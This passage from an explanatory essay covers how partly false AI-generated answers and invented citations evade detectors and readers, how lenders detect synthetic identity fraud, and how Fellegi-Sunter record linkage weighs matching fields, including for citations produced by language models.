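The detector flagged no correct answers when the false answers came from other questions on the same general topic, but it flagged every correct answer when the false ones were plausible errors written by ChatGPT. On the kind of data Yamada and Arase used, it flagged 87.7% of correct answers. It also flagged 50% of correct biographies by GPT-3, an older model, but that figure is uncertain because only about 19 of the 238 biographies were correct.

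A user could reduce the false alarms by changing the threshold, but the detector would then miss more errors. At a threshold that missed a third of ChatGPT's errors, it would still flag an estimated 78% of correct answers. When Sinha asked GPT-4o-mini whether each answer was faithful to the source, GPT-4o-mini also missed a third of the errors but flagged only 7% of correct answers. The errors were therefore detectable, but the embeddings did not capture the difference between them and correct answers.

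These results support the common belief that partly false answers are harder to catch, at least for detectors that measure how similar an answer is to its source. Such detectors have more trouble with an answer that keeps most of the source's wording and changes one fact than with an answer about something else. Detectors that check the claims can do well on the same small changes. In MedFabric, GPT-4o did well when given the right passage, while embedding models used alone scored between 41% and 48% on the same pairs.

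### How readers respond to mixed answers

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested 419 US adults in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They had ChatGPT write correct answers to 54 general questions, then add minor or major errors to each answer. One correct answer described something as white. The version with a minor error called it pale violet, and the version with a major error called it neon green and said this was a closely guarded secret of space agencies.

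Each participant rated the accuracy of 18 answers on a five-point scale. They rated 72.3% of the correct answers as accurate. They rated 52.9% of the answers with major errors as inaccurate, but only 28.6% of those with minor errors. Random ratings would be correct 40% of the time.

Because "unsure" counted as a mistake, a score below chance doesn't necessarily mean that participants found the answers with minor errors convincing. The average rating for these answers was 3.21, close to the midpoint of 3, which meant "unsure", so some participants may have had doubts they could not settle. Both the minor and the major errors were added to true answers, so the experiment compares subtle errors with glaring ones and doesn't include wholly invented answers.

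Half of the participants saw a general warning that the responses might contain inaccurate information, with no indication of where the errors were. The warning raised detection of minor errors from 25.3% to 31.8% and of major errors from 48.4% to 57.4%, without significantly changing ratings of correct answers.

Experiments on misinformation give more direct evidence about whether true details make false ones harder to catch. *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability* (2022) tested Tennyson's claim that "a lie which is part a truth is a harder matter to fight". In its first experiment, 287 people each rated a made-up social media post that joined two statements with "therefore". One post began with the true statement that sustainable practices may be costly for businesses and ended with the false one that sustainability means choosing the environment over people.

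People rated posts that began with a true statement as more truthful than posts that began with a false one. Whether the second statement was true made no significant difference, so a post that went from true to false was rated about as truthful as a wholly true one. The opening statement can therefore make a false statement that follows it more believable, or a true one less so.

Participants rated each post as a whole, so the results don't show how much they believed the false half. A second experiment with 425 people used posts about genetically modified crops. At first, the effect appeared only in people who scored low on a scale of how readily someone finds meaningless sentences profound. High scorers rated all four kinds of post about equally truthful. After everyone saw a note challenging the post, high scorers showed the effect too.

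False statements can also affect people who have reason to reject them. In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein gave people narratives that mixed true and explicitly false statements. People later misremembered false statements as true, and those statements influenced their judgments even without distraction during the task.

A chatbot's explanation, like true details, may make a wrong answer look well founded. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a user study in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on the incorrect answers when they saw inconsistencies or were given sources, which offer a way to test an answer.

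### Lies inside true accounts

Psychologists call a lie within an otherwise true account an embedded lie, and a wholly false account an outright lie. Most research on detecting lies from what people say has used outright lies, according to *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners*. But embedding lies is a common strategy. In *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars*, people who considered themselves good liars reported embedding their lies in truthful information. The paper suggests that their statements may closely resemble honest ones because they draw on real memories.

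*When lies are mostly truthful* describes embedded lies as harder to identify than deception in general, but the studies it reviews have mixed results. One found no difference in quality between lies inside truthful statements and lies inside fabricated ones, which suggests that the surrounding truth doesn't improve the lie itself.

A partly false account can still look more honest overall than a wholly invented one. *Cues to deception* examined three verbal cues in truthful accounts, embedded lies and outright lies. *When lies are mostly truthful* reports that only the number of complications, or details about what made a situation more difficult, differed significantly. Outright lies differed from truthful accounts more than embedded lies did. We would expect this if the true parts of an account add signs of honesty and dilute the signs of lying.

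The cues may not carry over to language models, because they depend on how people remember and invent events. But dilution can affect any check that gives a whole text one score. Scoring each sentence separately would avoid this if the false sentence looks suspicious by itself.

### Invented references that pass expert review

Total fabrications can be hard to catch, even for experts. The papers in which Ansari found invented citations at NeurIPS 2025 had all passed peer review. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe whose title refers to 300 papers with hallucinated references at the ACL conferences on language technology. Nahar and colleagues mention a lawyer who used ChatGPT to draft a legal document that cited a nonexistent precedent.

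We can't calculate a detection rate from these cases because we don't know how many invented references reviewers caught before publication. We also don't know whether they would have caught more or fewer references that mixed real and invented details. But the cases do show that expertise is not enough if nobody looks a reference up. An invented title with plausible authors and a real journal can look as ordinary as a real reference with the wrong year.

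The common belief that partly false answers are harder to catch is therefore right in a limited sense. A small, plausible change to a true text is often harder to notice than a glaring error, especially for a detector that relies on similarity or a reader who has no source to check. In a long answer, the false part may be hard to find even after someone notices a problem.

Whether partly false answers are harder to catch than wholly invented ones depends on the evidence available. A checker with the right record can see that a date or dose is wrong and correct it from the same record. An invented reference has no record, so the checker has to decide whether a failed search means that the work doesn't exist or that the search missed it. Records help less with false combinations, because each claim may match a real record that belongs to someone else.

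## How do lenders and credit bureaus detect identities built from real and false data?

A synthetic identity is a made-up person assembled from false data and often some real data that belongs to someone else. A fraudster uses it to borrow money and then disappears. In ordinary identity theft, the fraudster poses as a real person, who may soon notice strange charges on a statement. With a synthetic identity, there is no such person to complain, so the lender may discover the fraud only when its debt collectors can't find the borrower.

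*Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019), the first of several papers on the problem from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, describes three ways to make a synthetic identity: invent every detail, slightly alter a real person's details, or combine real details with false ones. Its example of a combination is Sam, a married 30-year-old copywriter with two children. The fraudster invented Sam's name and birth date but took a five-year-old's Social Security number from a data breach. The US government created these nine-digit numbers in 1936 to track people's earnings and benefits. Lenders now use them to tell people apart, because each number is unique and rarely changes.

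### Why each detail passes a separate check

A US bank must collect at least a name, birth date, address and Social Security or taxpayer number before opening an account, according to the Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019). Suppose a bank checks each of Sam's details separately and then compares them with the government's record for the number.

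| Detail | Checked separately | Compared with the record for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security number | Real | Match |
| Name | Plausible | Conflict |
| Birth date | Plausible for a father of two | Conflict, because the holder is five |
| Post office box | Receives mail | Missing, because the comparison doesn't cover addresses |

Each detail passes when checked separately. The false part is the claim that the details belong to one person, and only comparing them with each other tests that claim.

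The fraudster can also create a credit record that makes Sam seem real. When Sam first applies for a loan, the lender requests his file from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing. The bureau has no file, so the lender usually rejects the application, but the request leads the bureau to open a file. US law requires this whether or not anyone has confirmed the applicant's identity, according to the Federal Reserve's *Mitigating Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2020). The next lender finds a file with Sam's name, number and birth date, and may take it as proof that he is real. But the file only repeats what the fraudster wrote on the first application, so a match between the file and an application adds no evidence that Sam exists.

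The file can also cause trouble for the number's real owner, because bureaus and lenders generally presume that the first person to establish credit under a number is its rightful holder. Fraudsters favour the numbers of children, elderly people and homeless people, who seldom check their credit. A child whose number was used may have to prove their identity when they apply for a car loan or student loan at 18.

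The fraudster then makes Sam look creditworthy by repaying small purchases on time for months or years. A faster method, called piggybacking, is to pay someone with good credit to add Sam to their card as an authorised user, which often lets Sam benefit from that person's credit history. ID Analytics, a fraud-detection company, estimated that nearly half of synthetic identities use this method. Once Sam's credit limit is high enough, the fraudster spends all of it and disappears.

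In 2013, US prosecutors charged 18 people over a scheme that had created more than 7,000 synthetic identities, obtained more than 25,000 credit cards and stolen over $200 million. According to the Federal Reserve, the ring combined invented personal details with identification numbers the government had not yet issued. It also set up 80 sham companies, which reported false repayments to credit bureaus.

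Lenders have the best chance of catching a synthetic identity when someone first applies with it. They tend not to check a customer's identity again after opening the account, as the Federal Reserve's *Allure of a Synthetic to a Fraudster* notes, and by then the customer's payments look normal.

### Checking the details together

Lenders can check most directly by asking the Social Security Administration whether an applicant's name, Social Security number and birth date belong together. Since 2020 the agency, which issues the numbers, has run an electronic service for this called eCBSV. Before submitting the details, the lender gets the applicant's written consent, which can be signed electronically.

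The Social Security Administration's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service* sets out the current rules. Only financial institutions and companies acting for them may use the service. The lender receives a "yes" if the name, birth date and Social Security number together match the agency's record. Otherwise, it receives a "no" and a list of the details that didn't match. The response also includes a notice of death if the record contains one. For Sam, the result should be a "no" that lists the name and birth date.

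Until 2025, lenders received a "no" from the verification service without a reason. For *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed 16 companies that used the service or might use it. Ten of them found the bare answer of limited use. A "no" could mean fraud, a mistyped birth date, or a name that differed from the one on record. One company limited its use of the service because false mismatches could make it turn away legitimate customers.

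Agency officials kept the answer short because they feared that fraudsters could learn to exploit the service's tolerance for common typing errors in some fields. With a more detailed answer, for example, a fraudster who had the right name and number but the wrong birth date would know which detail to change.

The Social Security Administration promised fuller results from its eCBSV verification service in March 2025, in *Social Security Announces Cost Reduction and Enhancements Plan* (2025), and introduced them on 31 May. To make the service harder for fraudsters to exploit, the agency bars lenders from telling applicants which detail failed, according to its *Addendum to the Supporting Statement*. The rule also keeps honest applicants from learning what to correct. If the lender submitted the details correctly and the applicant still disputes the result, the agency's *eCBSV Frequently Asked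 Questions* advises the lender to send the applicant to a local Social Security office.

The new terms also forbid users from publishing any analysis of the results. Lenders could learn from their own customers how often the service rejects real people, but they can't release that figure.

Price affects how many applicants lenders check. Since April 2025, the annual fee has ranged from $5,100 for up to 10,000 checks to about $5.9 million for up to 200 million. A lender that uses its full allowance pays 51 cents a check at the lowest level and about 3 cents at the highest. Before the agency cut its fees, several companies told GAO that they had used the service less as prices rose, mainly by reserving it for riskier customers or products.

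Even a "yes" doesn't prove who the applicant is, because a thief who has a real person's name, number and birth date will pass. Experts whom the Federal Reserve consulted expected better checks on synthetic identities to push fraudsters towards this kind of theft.

The agency's records also have gaps. In October 2026 it announced that it had added 17 million missing dates of death. Before that, a lender checking one of those people's Social Security numbers could have received a match with no notice that the holder was dead. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026) also reports corrections to nearly 15% of active numbers since January 2025. The corrections it lists concern deaths and citizenship, while eCBSV matches names and birth dates, so that percentage is not an error rate for eCBSV.

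### What lenders lost when the numbers became random

Lenders could once use the digits of a Social Security number to tell roughly where and when it was issued. The first three digits indicated a person's state of origin, and the rest followed a predictable order over time. If a 30-year-old applicant claimed to have grown up in Ohio but gave a number issued in Oregon five years earlier, the lender could spot the conflicts with the applicant's age and home state without contacting the government.

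On 25 June 2011 the Social Security Administration began assigning Social Security numbers at random, so lenders can't tell where or when a number issued since then was assigned. They also find it harder to recognise a number that nobody holds, which helps fraudsters who make numbers up. ID Analytics estimated that nearly 40% of synthetic identities use a randomised number. Lenders can still check whether an older number's place and date of issue fit an applicant's claimed home state and age, but a careful fraudster can choose details that match.

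The change did give lenders one new clue. The Federal Reserve lists a Social Security number issued after 2011 as a common feature of synthetic identities. Most Americans receive their number as infants, so an adult with a number that recent was unusual in 2019. But immigrants who arrive as adults also have recent numbers. The clue will become less useful from 2029, when the first children born after the change turn 18 and begin to borrow.

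### Comparing an application with a life

Other signals come from gaps in the records people usually build up as they age. The Federal Reserve gives the example of a 40-year-old applicant whose credit file is only six months old. Another example is a 50-year-old with a six-month-old email address and no active account more than five years old. A new credit file or email address is not suspicious by itself, but it is unusual for someone that age.

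The order in which records appear can also help expose a synthetic identity. A real person usually has a birth record, and perhaps a driving licence, before applying for credit. A synthetic identity is more likely to appear first at a credit bureau, because the credit application creates its first record. LexisNexis, a data company, found that the number of identities first reported by a credit bureau had increased sharply since 2011, and rose by 800% in 2015, while the total number of new identities from births and immigration stayed roughly constant. This is consistent with an increase in synthetic identities, but it doesn't show how many of the new files were false.

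### Comparing applicants with one another

A fraudster who runs many identities has to receive cards and answer calls for all of them. A separate address, phone and computer for each would be expensive, so the identities often have these in common. Lenders therefore look for applicants who share a Social Security number, address, phone number or device, a method called link analysis.

Some of these links are stronger evidence than others. The government issues each Social Security number to one person, so when two names share a number, there are few innocent explanations beyond a typing error or a change of name. A shared address is weaker evidence because families and housemates live together. The ring that prosecutors charged in 2013 used 1,800 mailing addresses for its 7,000 identities, or about four per address, which is no more than in many family homes.

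Identities can also be linked as authorised users on the same credit card. Parents often add their children to a card, so a few users with the same surname or city are normal. Dozens of users on one card are unusual, as is a group with no common surname or city whose members appear together on several accounts. These users may be customers of a piggybacking scheme, or synthetic identities that a fraudster is using to build up one another's credit.

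Once a lender confirms that one identity is false, it can follow these links to others. But lenders often record the loss as an ordinary bad debt, because a fraudster who vanishes looks much like a customer who can't pay. When that happens, nobody examines the linked accounts. The bureau removes the unpaid debt from the file after seven years, and the fraudster can use the identity again.

A single lender also sees only its own applicants. The Federal Reserve describes a service provider that searches for links across hundreds of financial institutions, so it can find a shared address or number even when it appears only once at each institution.

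Credit bureaus now sell scores for detecting these identities. *TransUnion adds synthetic identity fraud, credit washing risk scores* (McConvey, 2026) reports that TransUnion, one of the large US bureaus, launched scores in October 2026 for the risk of synthetic identity fraud and of credit washing. Credit washing means disputing genuine debts as identity theft so that the bureau will delete them. A fraudster may file so many disputes at once that lenders can't investigate them all within the four days the law allows. The false identity then has a clean record and can borrow again.

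### How many do older models miss?

ID Analytics estimated that older fraud models failed to flag 85% to 95% of applicants it had identified as synthetic. Lenders used these models to catch identity thieves, who have to spend quickly before the victim notices. A fraudster who repays small debts for a year doesn't behave like that, so the models have little to detect.

The estimate covers only the applicants that ID Analytics identified as synthetic. Suppose 1,000 synthetic identities apply for credit and the company recognises 600 of them. If the older models flagged 60 of those 600, they missed 90% of the known cases, but we can't tell how many of the other 400 they flagged. Some of the applicants the company identified might also be real people with unusual records. The Federal Reserve describes them as "identified as synthetic identities", but in later papers it calls them "potential"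 or "likely" ones. ID Analytics also had a commercial interest in showing that older products failed. The estimate is reasonable evidence that models designed to detect identity theft are poor at detecting synthetic identities, but the exact percentage is much less certain.

Lenders couldn't determine which applicants are synthetic by waiting to see who repays. TransUnion found that, on average, lenders wrote off less than 30% of likely synthetic accounts as bad debt. The Federal Reserve infers that the rest were temporarily behaving like normal accounts, but some may have belonged to normal customers.

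Newer models may do better. A credit union told the Federal Reserve that its machine-learning tool flagged about 85% of synthetic applications in early tests. We can't compare this directly with the older models' results, because the two companies may have defined synthetic identities differently. The 85% also doesn't measure how often the tool flagged legitimate applications.

Estimates of the total cost vary even more. The consulting firm Auriemma put US lenders' losses at $6 billion in 2016, and GAO cites a later estimate of $20 billion for 2020. Yet in 2021 financial institutions sent the US Treasury about 3,000 reports of suspicious activity involving synthetic identities, totaling only $182 million. GAO considers this figure too low because many cases go undetected and are recorded as ordinary credit losses.

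### Real people who look synthetic

Synthetic identities are rare, which lowers a detector's precision. SentiLink, a software company, found them in 0.3% to 0.6% of new accounts, though its data came from smaller institutions. If 0.5% of applicants were synthetic, and a tool caught 85% of them but wrongly flagged 2% of real applicants, only 18% of its warnings would be correct.

A lender may find it worthwhile to screen for synthetic identities despite false alarms. Coalesce, an AI company, estimated that these identities account for less than 1% of loans but slightly more than 20% of losses, and that each costs 4.6 times as much as a typical credit loss. The lender saves money on every fraud it stops, but much of the harm from a false alarm falls on the real applicant who is turned away.

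Mistaken rejections mainly affect people with short credit files. According to the Federal Reserve, these include immigrants and people who were formerly poor or in prison, many of whom have only recently gained access to credit. The Federal Reserve recommends combining several signals so that lenders don't reject someone for a short file alone.

Combining warning signs helps less when they have the same innocent cause. A woman who moved to the United States last year at the age of 40 has a short credit file, a recent Social Security number and no earlier American records, and she may share an address with other new arrivals. All four signs could result from the move, so a lender that counted them as separate pieces of evidence would be far too confident that her identity was synthetic.

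A check against a different source could clear Bob's wife. Her name, Social Security number and birth date should match the Social Security Administration's record, whereas Sam's would not. The Federal Reserve cites a proposal to check applicants against state driving-licence records as well. Even these checks can wrongly reject her, for example if she applies as "Liz" when her official name is Elizabeth.

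### When a bureau merges two real people

A credit bureau can also create a false person by accident. It receives reports from many lenders and has to decide whose file each report belongs in. If it combines two people's records, the result is called a mixed file.

Suppose a mother and daughter are both called Maria Lopez and live at the same address. The daughter misses several payments on a car loan, and the lender reports the loan without her birth date and with one digit of her Social Security number wrong. The bureau may then add the loan to her mother's file. When the mother applies for a mortgage, the bank sees missed payments on a loan she never took out.

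Every entry in the file may be accurate. The loan exists, and a Maria Lopez at that address did miss the payments. If the mother disputes the entry and the bureau asks only whether the lender has such a customer, the lender will say yes. To find the error, someone has to compare the full number and birth date on the loan with the mother's. The file wrongly combines facts about different people, like the biography that joined facts about three men called John Hemming.

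The signals that expose synthetic identities don't help here. The mother's file is long, and she has appeared in other records throughout her life. Her name, Social Security number and birth date pass the eCBSV check because they are hers, but the check can't confirm that every debt in her file belongs to her.

US law requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, and it gives consumers the right to dispute errors. A bureau could avoid many mixed files by adding a record to a file only if every identifying detail matched exactly. But then a man who borrowed as both Bob and Robert might have two files, each with only part of his history and possibly short enough to make him look like a synthetic identity. To balance the risk of mixed files against the risk of split ones, a bureau has to decide how much weight to give a matching name,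 address or birth date, which is the central problem of record linkage.

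## How does record linkage decide whether details belong to the same thing?

Record linkage is a set of statistical methods for deciding whether two records describe the same person, work or thing. Census offices use it to remove duplicates, and hospitals use it to bring a patient's records together. Many records lack an identifying number, so they have to be matched on details such as names, addresses and dates, which can contain errors or change over time.

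Binette and Steorts (2022), in *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, trace record linkage to 1946, when Halbert Dunn imagined a "Book of Life" for each person, with record linkage assembling its pages. In 1959 Howard Newcombe and colleagues used a computer to link marriage records to birth records. In one pair, the wife's surname, the husband's initials and both birthplaces matched, but the husband's surname was Ayad on one record and Ayot on the other, and the wife's first initial was M on one and B on the other. No single detail could settle whether the records belonged to the same couple, so the program weighed the details together. It found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong.

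Ten years later, Fellegi and Sunter's *A Theory for Record Linkage* turned this approach into a general theory, which many programs still use. In record linkage, two records "match" if they describe the same thing. A single field, such as a surname, can agree, disagree or be missing.

### How agreement becomes evidence

The Fellegi-Sunter method needs two probabilities for each field: *m*, the chance that the field agrees when two records describe the same thing, and *u*, the chance that it agrees when they don't. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to a free record-linkage program, describes *m* as largely a measure of data quality and *u* as a measure of coincidence. Birth dates might agree in 98% of pairs that describe the same person, and differ in the rest because of errors. Two different people have the same sex about half the time, but the same birth date only about once in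 10,000 if their ages are spread evenly over 30 years.

The match weight of a field is the evidence it gives, in bits:

agreement adds log₂(*m*/*u*)

disagreement adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative

Each positive bit doubles the odds that the records match, and each negative bit halves them. Suppose a citation agrees with the record of a real article on author, venue (journal or conference) and year, but not on title. The values of *m* and *u* here are illustrative.

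| Field | *m* | *u* | Result | Weight in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 0.97 | 0.001 | Agrees | +9.92 |
| Venue | 0.90 | 0.02 | Agrees | +5.49 |
| Year | 0.90 | 0.08 | Agrees | +3.49 |
| Title | 0.95 | 0.0001 | Disagrees | −4.32 |
| Total | | | | +14.58 |

Author names agree 970 times as often in matching pairs as in non-matching pairs, and 970 is about 2 to the power 9.92, so this agreement adds 9.92 bits. Together the three agreements add 18.90 bits. Agreement on the title would have added 13.21 bits, but disagreement subtracts only 4.32, because 5% of citations to the right article are assumed to disagree on the title, perhaps because someone left out the subtitle. The total of 14.58 bits means this pattern of results is about 25,000 times as likely for a matching pair as for a non-matching pair.

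Fellegi and Sunter also let the weight depend on the value that agrees. Ignoring errors, agreement on a surname that 1% of people have adds about 6.6 bits, while agreement on one that 1 in 10,000 people have adds about 13.3. The same name can be stronger evidence in one place than in another. Winkler's *Overview of Record Linkage and Current Research Directions* (2006) gives the example of Martinez, which is relatively rare in Minneapolis but common in Los Angeles.

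### From a score to a decision

The weights measure how much the evidence changes the odds of a match, so the final probability also depends on the odds beforehand. Suppose a database holds a million articles, one of which is the cited work. For an article picked at random, the odds start at about one in a million, or −19.93 bits. Adding the 14.58 bits of evidence gives −5.35 bits, which is a probability of 2.4%. If a match were already as likely as not, the odds would start at 0 bits and the same evidence would raise the probability above 99.99%.

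Fellegi and Sunter's rule compares the evidence for a match with two thresholds. The program links pairs above the upper threshold, rejects pairs below the lower one, and leaves the rest for a person to examine, which is called clerical review.

To set the thresholds, the user first decides what share of non-matching pairs the program may wrongly link and what share of matching pairs it may wrongly reject. The program then ranks every possible pattern of agreement and disagreement by its total weight. It accepts patterns from the top until it reaches the limit on false links, and rejects patterns from the bottom until it reaches the limit on missed matches. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same error limits leaves fewer pairs for review. This is because the patterns at the top add the most true matches per false link.

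The actual error rates often differ from the ones the user chose, because *m* and *u* are estimates. Binette and Steorts cite an account of the 1990 US census in which staff set thresholds by "eyeballing" lists of candidate pairs. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) still describes the choice of thresholds as subjective.

Clerical review also takes a lot of labor. Winkler reports that computer matching in a 1990 census project reduced the estimated need from 3,000 people for three months to 200 people for six weeks. The 200 were still needed mainly because some forms lacked both a first name and an age, so reviewers had to find the information elsewhere or send someone to the address.

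Reviewers don't always agree with one another. In *Incorporating Conditional Dependence in Latent Class Models for Probabilistic Record Linkage* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019), two people judged each of about 11,000 pairs of hospital records. They disagreed on 7.6% of the pairs in one sample and 4% in another. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous pairs, so the rate for ordinary pairs would probably be lower.

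### Blocking, misspellings and missing details

Pairing every record in one file of 100,000 with every record in another gives 10 billion pairs. To avoid comparing them all, programs use blocking, which means comparing only records that agree on a chosen field. Newcombe's program used Soundex, a code that gives similar-sounding names the same letter and digits. Ayad and Ayot both become A300, so the program could compare their records despite the different spellings.

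Blocking can eliminate nearly all the comparisons between records. Daggy, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *A practical approach for incorporating dependence among fields in probabilistic record linkage*, looked for duplicates among 779,466 patient records in Marion County, Indiana. They compared only records with the same first and last names, which reduced the possible pairs from about 300 billion to 618,213.

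A program that blocks on names will never compare a woman's records from before and after she changed her surname at marriage. Fellegi and Sunter treat every pair that blocking excludes as rejected, so blocking reduces false links but increases missed matches. Programs often repeat the search with different fields, so a search by birth date, for example, can find her records.

Searching for a citation by author has the same effect. If the citation names the wrong author, the search may never find the real article. If every article in the results has the cited author, *u* for the author field is 1, so agreement on the author can't help to choose between them, and counting the full 9.92 bits would use the same evidence twice.

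Programs also need to recognise names that are similar but not identical. According to Winkler, 25% of first names and 15% of surnames in matching census records from St Louis were not spelled the same way. The Jaro-Winkler score, a common measure of similarity, ranges from 0 for names with little in common to 1 for identical ones. It starts with an average of three figures. The first two are the shares of each name's letters that also appear in roughly the same place in the other name, and the third is the share of those matching letters that are in the right order. "Marhta" and "Martha" have all six letters in common, but one pair is swapped, so the average is (1 + 1 + 5/6)/3, or 0.944. Because typing errors are less common at the start of a word, names that begin the same way get a bonus, which raises this score to 0.961.

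In *Using a Probabilistic Model to Assist Merging of Large-scale Administrative Records*, Enamorado, Fifield and Imai use such scores to classify names as different, similar or nearly identical, with thresholds at 0.88 and 0.94. Each level has its own probabilities for matching and non-matching pairs, so a near agreement can count as weaker evidence than a full one. But the scores reflect only spelling, so "Michelle" and "Michael" score higher (0.921) than "Tanya" and "Tonya" (0.880).

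Under Fellegi and Sunter's method, a missing field should add nothing to a pair's score, because it is not evidence for or against a match. Researchers often count missing values as disagreements anyway, as Xu and colleagues did to protect against false matches. Enamorado and colleagues object that a true match can have missing values, and their program leaves those fields out of the calculation. Leaving them out assumes that, among matching pairs and among non-matching pairs, whether a value is missing is unrelated to whether it would have agreed.

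Counting missing values as disagreements can also give real conflicts almost no weight. In the Marion County data, up to 95% of Social Security numbers were missing. Daggy and colleagues counted these as disagreements, so they estimated that the numbers agreed in only 2.5% of matching pairs. With an *m* that low, a disagreement subtracts only about 0.04 bits. Two records with different Social Security numbers would therefore lose hardly any more than two records with no number, although a conflict between two recorded numbers is much stronger evidence that they belong to different people.

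### Estimating the weights

Usually nobody knows in advance which pairs match, so the program has to estimate *m* and *u* from the files. Fellegi and Sunter showed how to do this with three fields by counting how often each combination of fields agrees. The counts give seven equations for seven unknowns: *m* and *u* for each field, and the number of matching pairs.

Most modern programs use expectation-maximisation, which improves a guess step by step. The program starts with guesses for *m*, *u* and the share of pairs that match, and uses them to calculate the probability that each pair matches. It then recalculates *m* and *u*, counting a pair with a probability of 0.9 as nine-tenths of a match and one-tenth of a non-match.

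Suppose three pairs have match probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the surname agrees in the first two. The probabilities add up to 1.6 matches, of which 1.5 have the same surname, so the new *m* is 1.5/1.6, or 0.94. The remaining 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 add up to 1.4 non-matches, of which 0.5 have the same surname, so the new *u* is 0.5/1.4, or 0.36. The program uses these values to update the probabilities and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

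Enamorado and colleagues used expectation-maximisation to link two files of more than 160 million US voters each. They matched about 95% of voters, roughly 30 percentage points more than exact matching did. But the method separates pairs into two groups whose fields agree at different rates, and those groups may not be the matches and the non-matches. Winkler recommends using it when more than 5% of the pairs match.

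Weights from one set of records may also be wrong for another. Winkler notes that *m* for first names can differ significantly between a city and a neighbouring suburb, largely because some files have more typing errors than others.

### Fields that agree together

Adding the weights is correct only if the fields are independent, both among matching pairs and among non-matching pairs. For example, if the records of two different people agree on the first name Mary, they will almost certainly agree on sex too. In *Tutorial on the Fellegi-Sunter Model for Record Linkage*, Fellegi therefore suggests treating first name and sex as one field.

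Members of a family often have the same surname, telephone number and postcode. A program that adds a separate weight for each of these matches counts their shared home several times and may mistake one relative for another, as in the credit file that mixed a mother's debts with her daughter's.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect on records from two Indiana hospitals. They first took pairs of records with the same Social Security number and compared them on postcode, telephone number, middle initial, surname and sex. Reviewers judged that 97% of these pairs matched, but the standard method estimated 44%. It still ranked the pairs fairly well, with an AUC of about 85%, compared with about 90% for methods that allowed for related fields.

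The assumption did less harm when the fields distinguished people better. Xu and colleagues compared Social Security number, birth date, telephone number and postcode for pairs of records with the same first and last names. Some of these fields were also related, but every method had an AUC above 99%.

To find related fields, Daggy and colleagues check whether two fields agree together more often than independence predicts. In the Marion County data, telephone number and postcode had a correlation 0.155 higher than expected, about three times the level at which they recommend acting. When they allowed for this, the program declared 1,082 pairs to be matches, down from 1,152. They didn't check the pairs by hand, so we don't know how many of those 70 were false matches.

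Two related fields can be combined into one with four possible results: both agree, only the first agrees, only the second agrees, or neither does. With more fields, there are soon too many combinations to manage, so researchers instead add terms to the formula for particular pairs of fields. In *Score test for assessing the conditional dependence in latent class models*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) found in simulations that adding the wrong terms could make matching less accurate than ignoring the relationships between fields. They therefore stress the need to identify the right terms.

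### When a language model writes the citation

Record linkage is already common in work on citations. Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for academic works, makes more than 1.8 billion references available. Guenci, Heibi and colleagues (2025) report in *A pipeline for matching bibliographic references with incomplete metadata* that about 698 million of them lack an identifier for the cited work. The matching programs they review allow for abbreviated journal names, misspelled authors and publication years that are off by one, which are errors that people and publishers make when they describe real works.

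A language model can produce a different kind of error. If it invents an article on image recognition, it may name a well-known researcher in that area as the author, and place the article at the area's main conference in a year when the topic was popular. That researcher may well have published a real article at that conference that year. The invented citation would then match the real record on author, conference and year, even though the model was not describing that article.

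Chance agreement is much more likely for such citations, so *u* is higher. Suppose, again for illustration, that *u* is 0.5 for the author, 0.3 for the venue and 0.3 for the year, and that everything else stays the same.

| Field | Result | Weight with clerical errors | Weight with a model's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Agrees | +9.92 | +0.96 |
| Venue | Agrees | +5.49 | +1.58 |
| Year | Agrees | +3.49 | +1.58 |
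| Title | Disagrees | −4.32 | −4.32 |
| Total | | +14.58 | −0.20 |

The three agreements now add about 4.1 bits instead of 18.90, so the wrong title makes the total slightly negative. If the probability of a match was 50% beforehand, it is now 47% instead of more than 99.99%. This drop comes entirely from the higher chance of agreeing by coincidence, since the citation and the record are the same in both cases.

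Agreement on details that are easy to guess is weak evidence, and weights estimated from honest clerical errors overrate it. Fellegi and Sunter allow weights from one pair of files to be used on another only if the same process produced the records in both pairs. A language model is a new process, so the weights need to be estimated again. One way would be to collect citations that a model is known to have invented, find the closest real article to each, and count how often each field agrees.

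The real values of *u* would vary with the subject and the model. The example also leaves *m* unchanged, although a model that has learned about a real article may get its title wrong more or less often than a person would.

The fields in a model's citation are also likely to be related. After naming a researcher, a model may choose a conference where that person often publishes. Suppose the author agrees by chance half the time, the venue agrees in 60% of those cases, and the year agrees in 40% of the cases where both author and venue agree. All three then agree 12% of the time, rather than the 4.5% expected if the fields were independent and had the earlier values. The agreements now add only 2.7 bits, and the total falls to −1.6.

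Details that are hard to guess, such as a page number, can be strong evidence of which record they came from, even in a hybrid reference with an invented title.

### How a high total can hide a conflict

Because the method adds the weights, several agreements can outweigh a serious disagreement. In an example from Splink's guide, two records agree on first name, surname and email address but not on birth date or city. The disagreements subtract 1.97 and 1.12 bits, while the email address alone adds 8.00. With the starting odds included, the total is 9.48 bits, which means a match probability of about 99.9%.

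In the original citation example, a title mismatch could cancel the 18.90 bits from the other fields only if titles disagreed in fewer than about one in 490,000 correct citations. No real collection of references is likely to be that accurate. The rate of honest errors limits the penalty for any disagreement, even one that doesn't look like an honest error.

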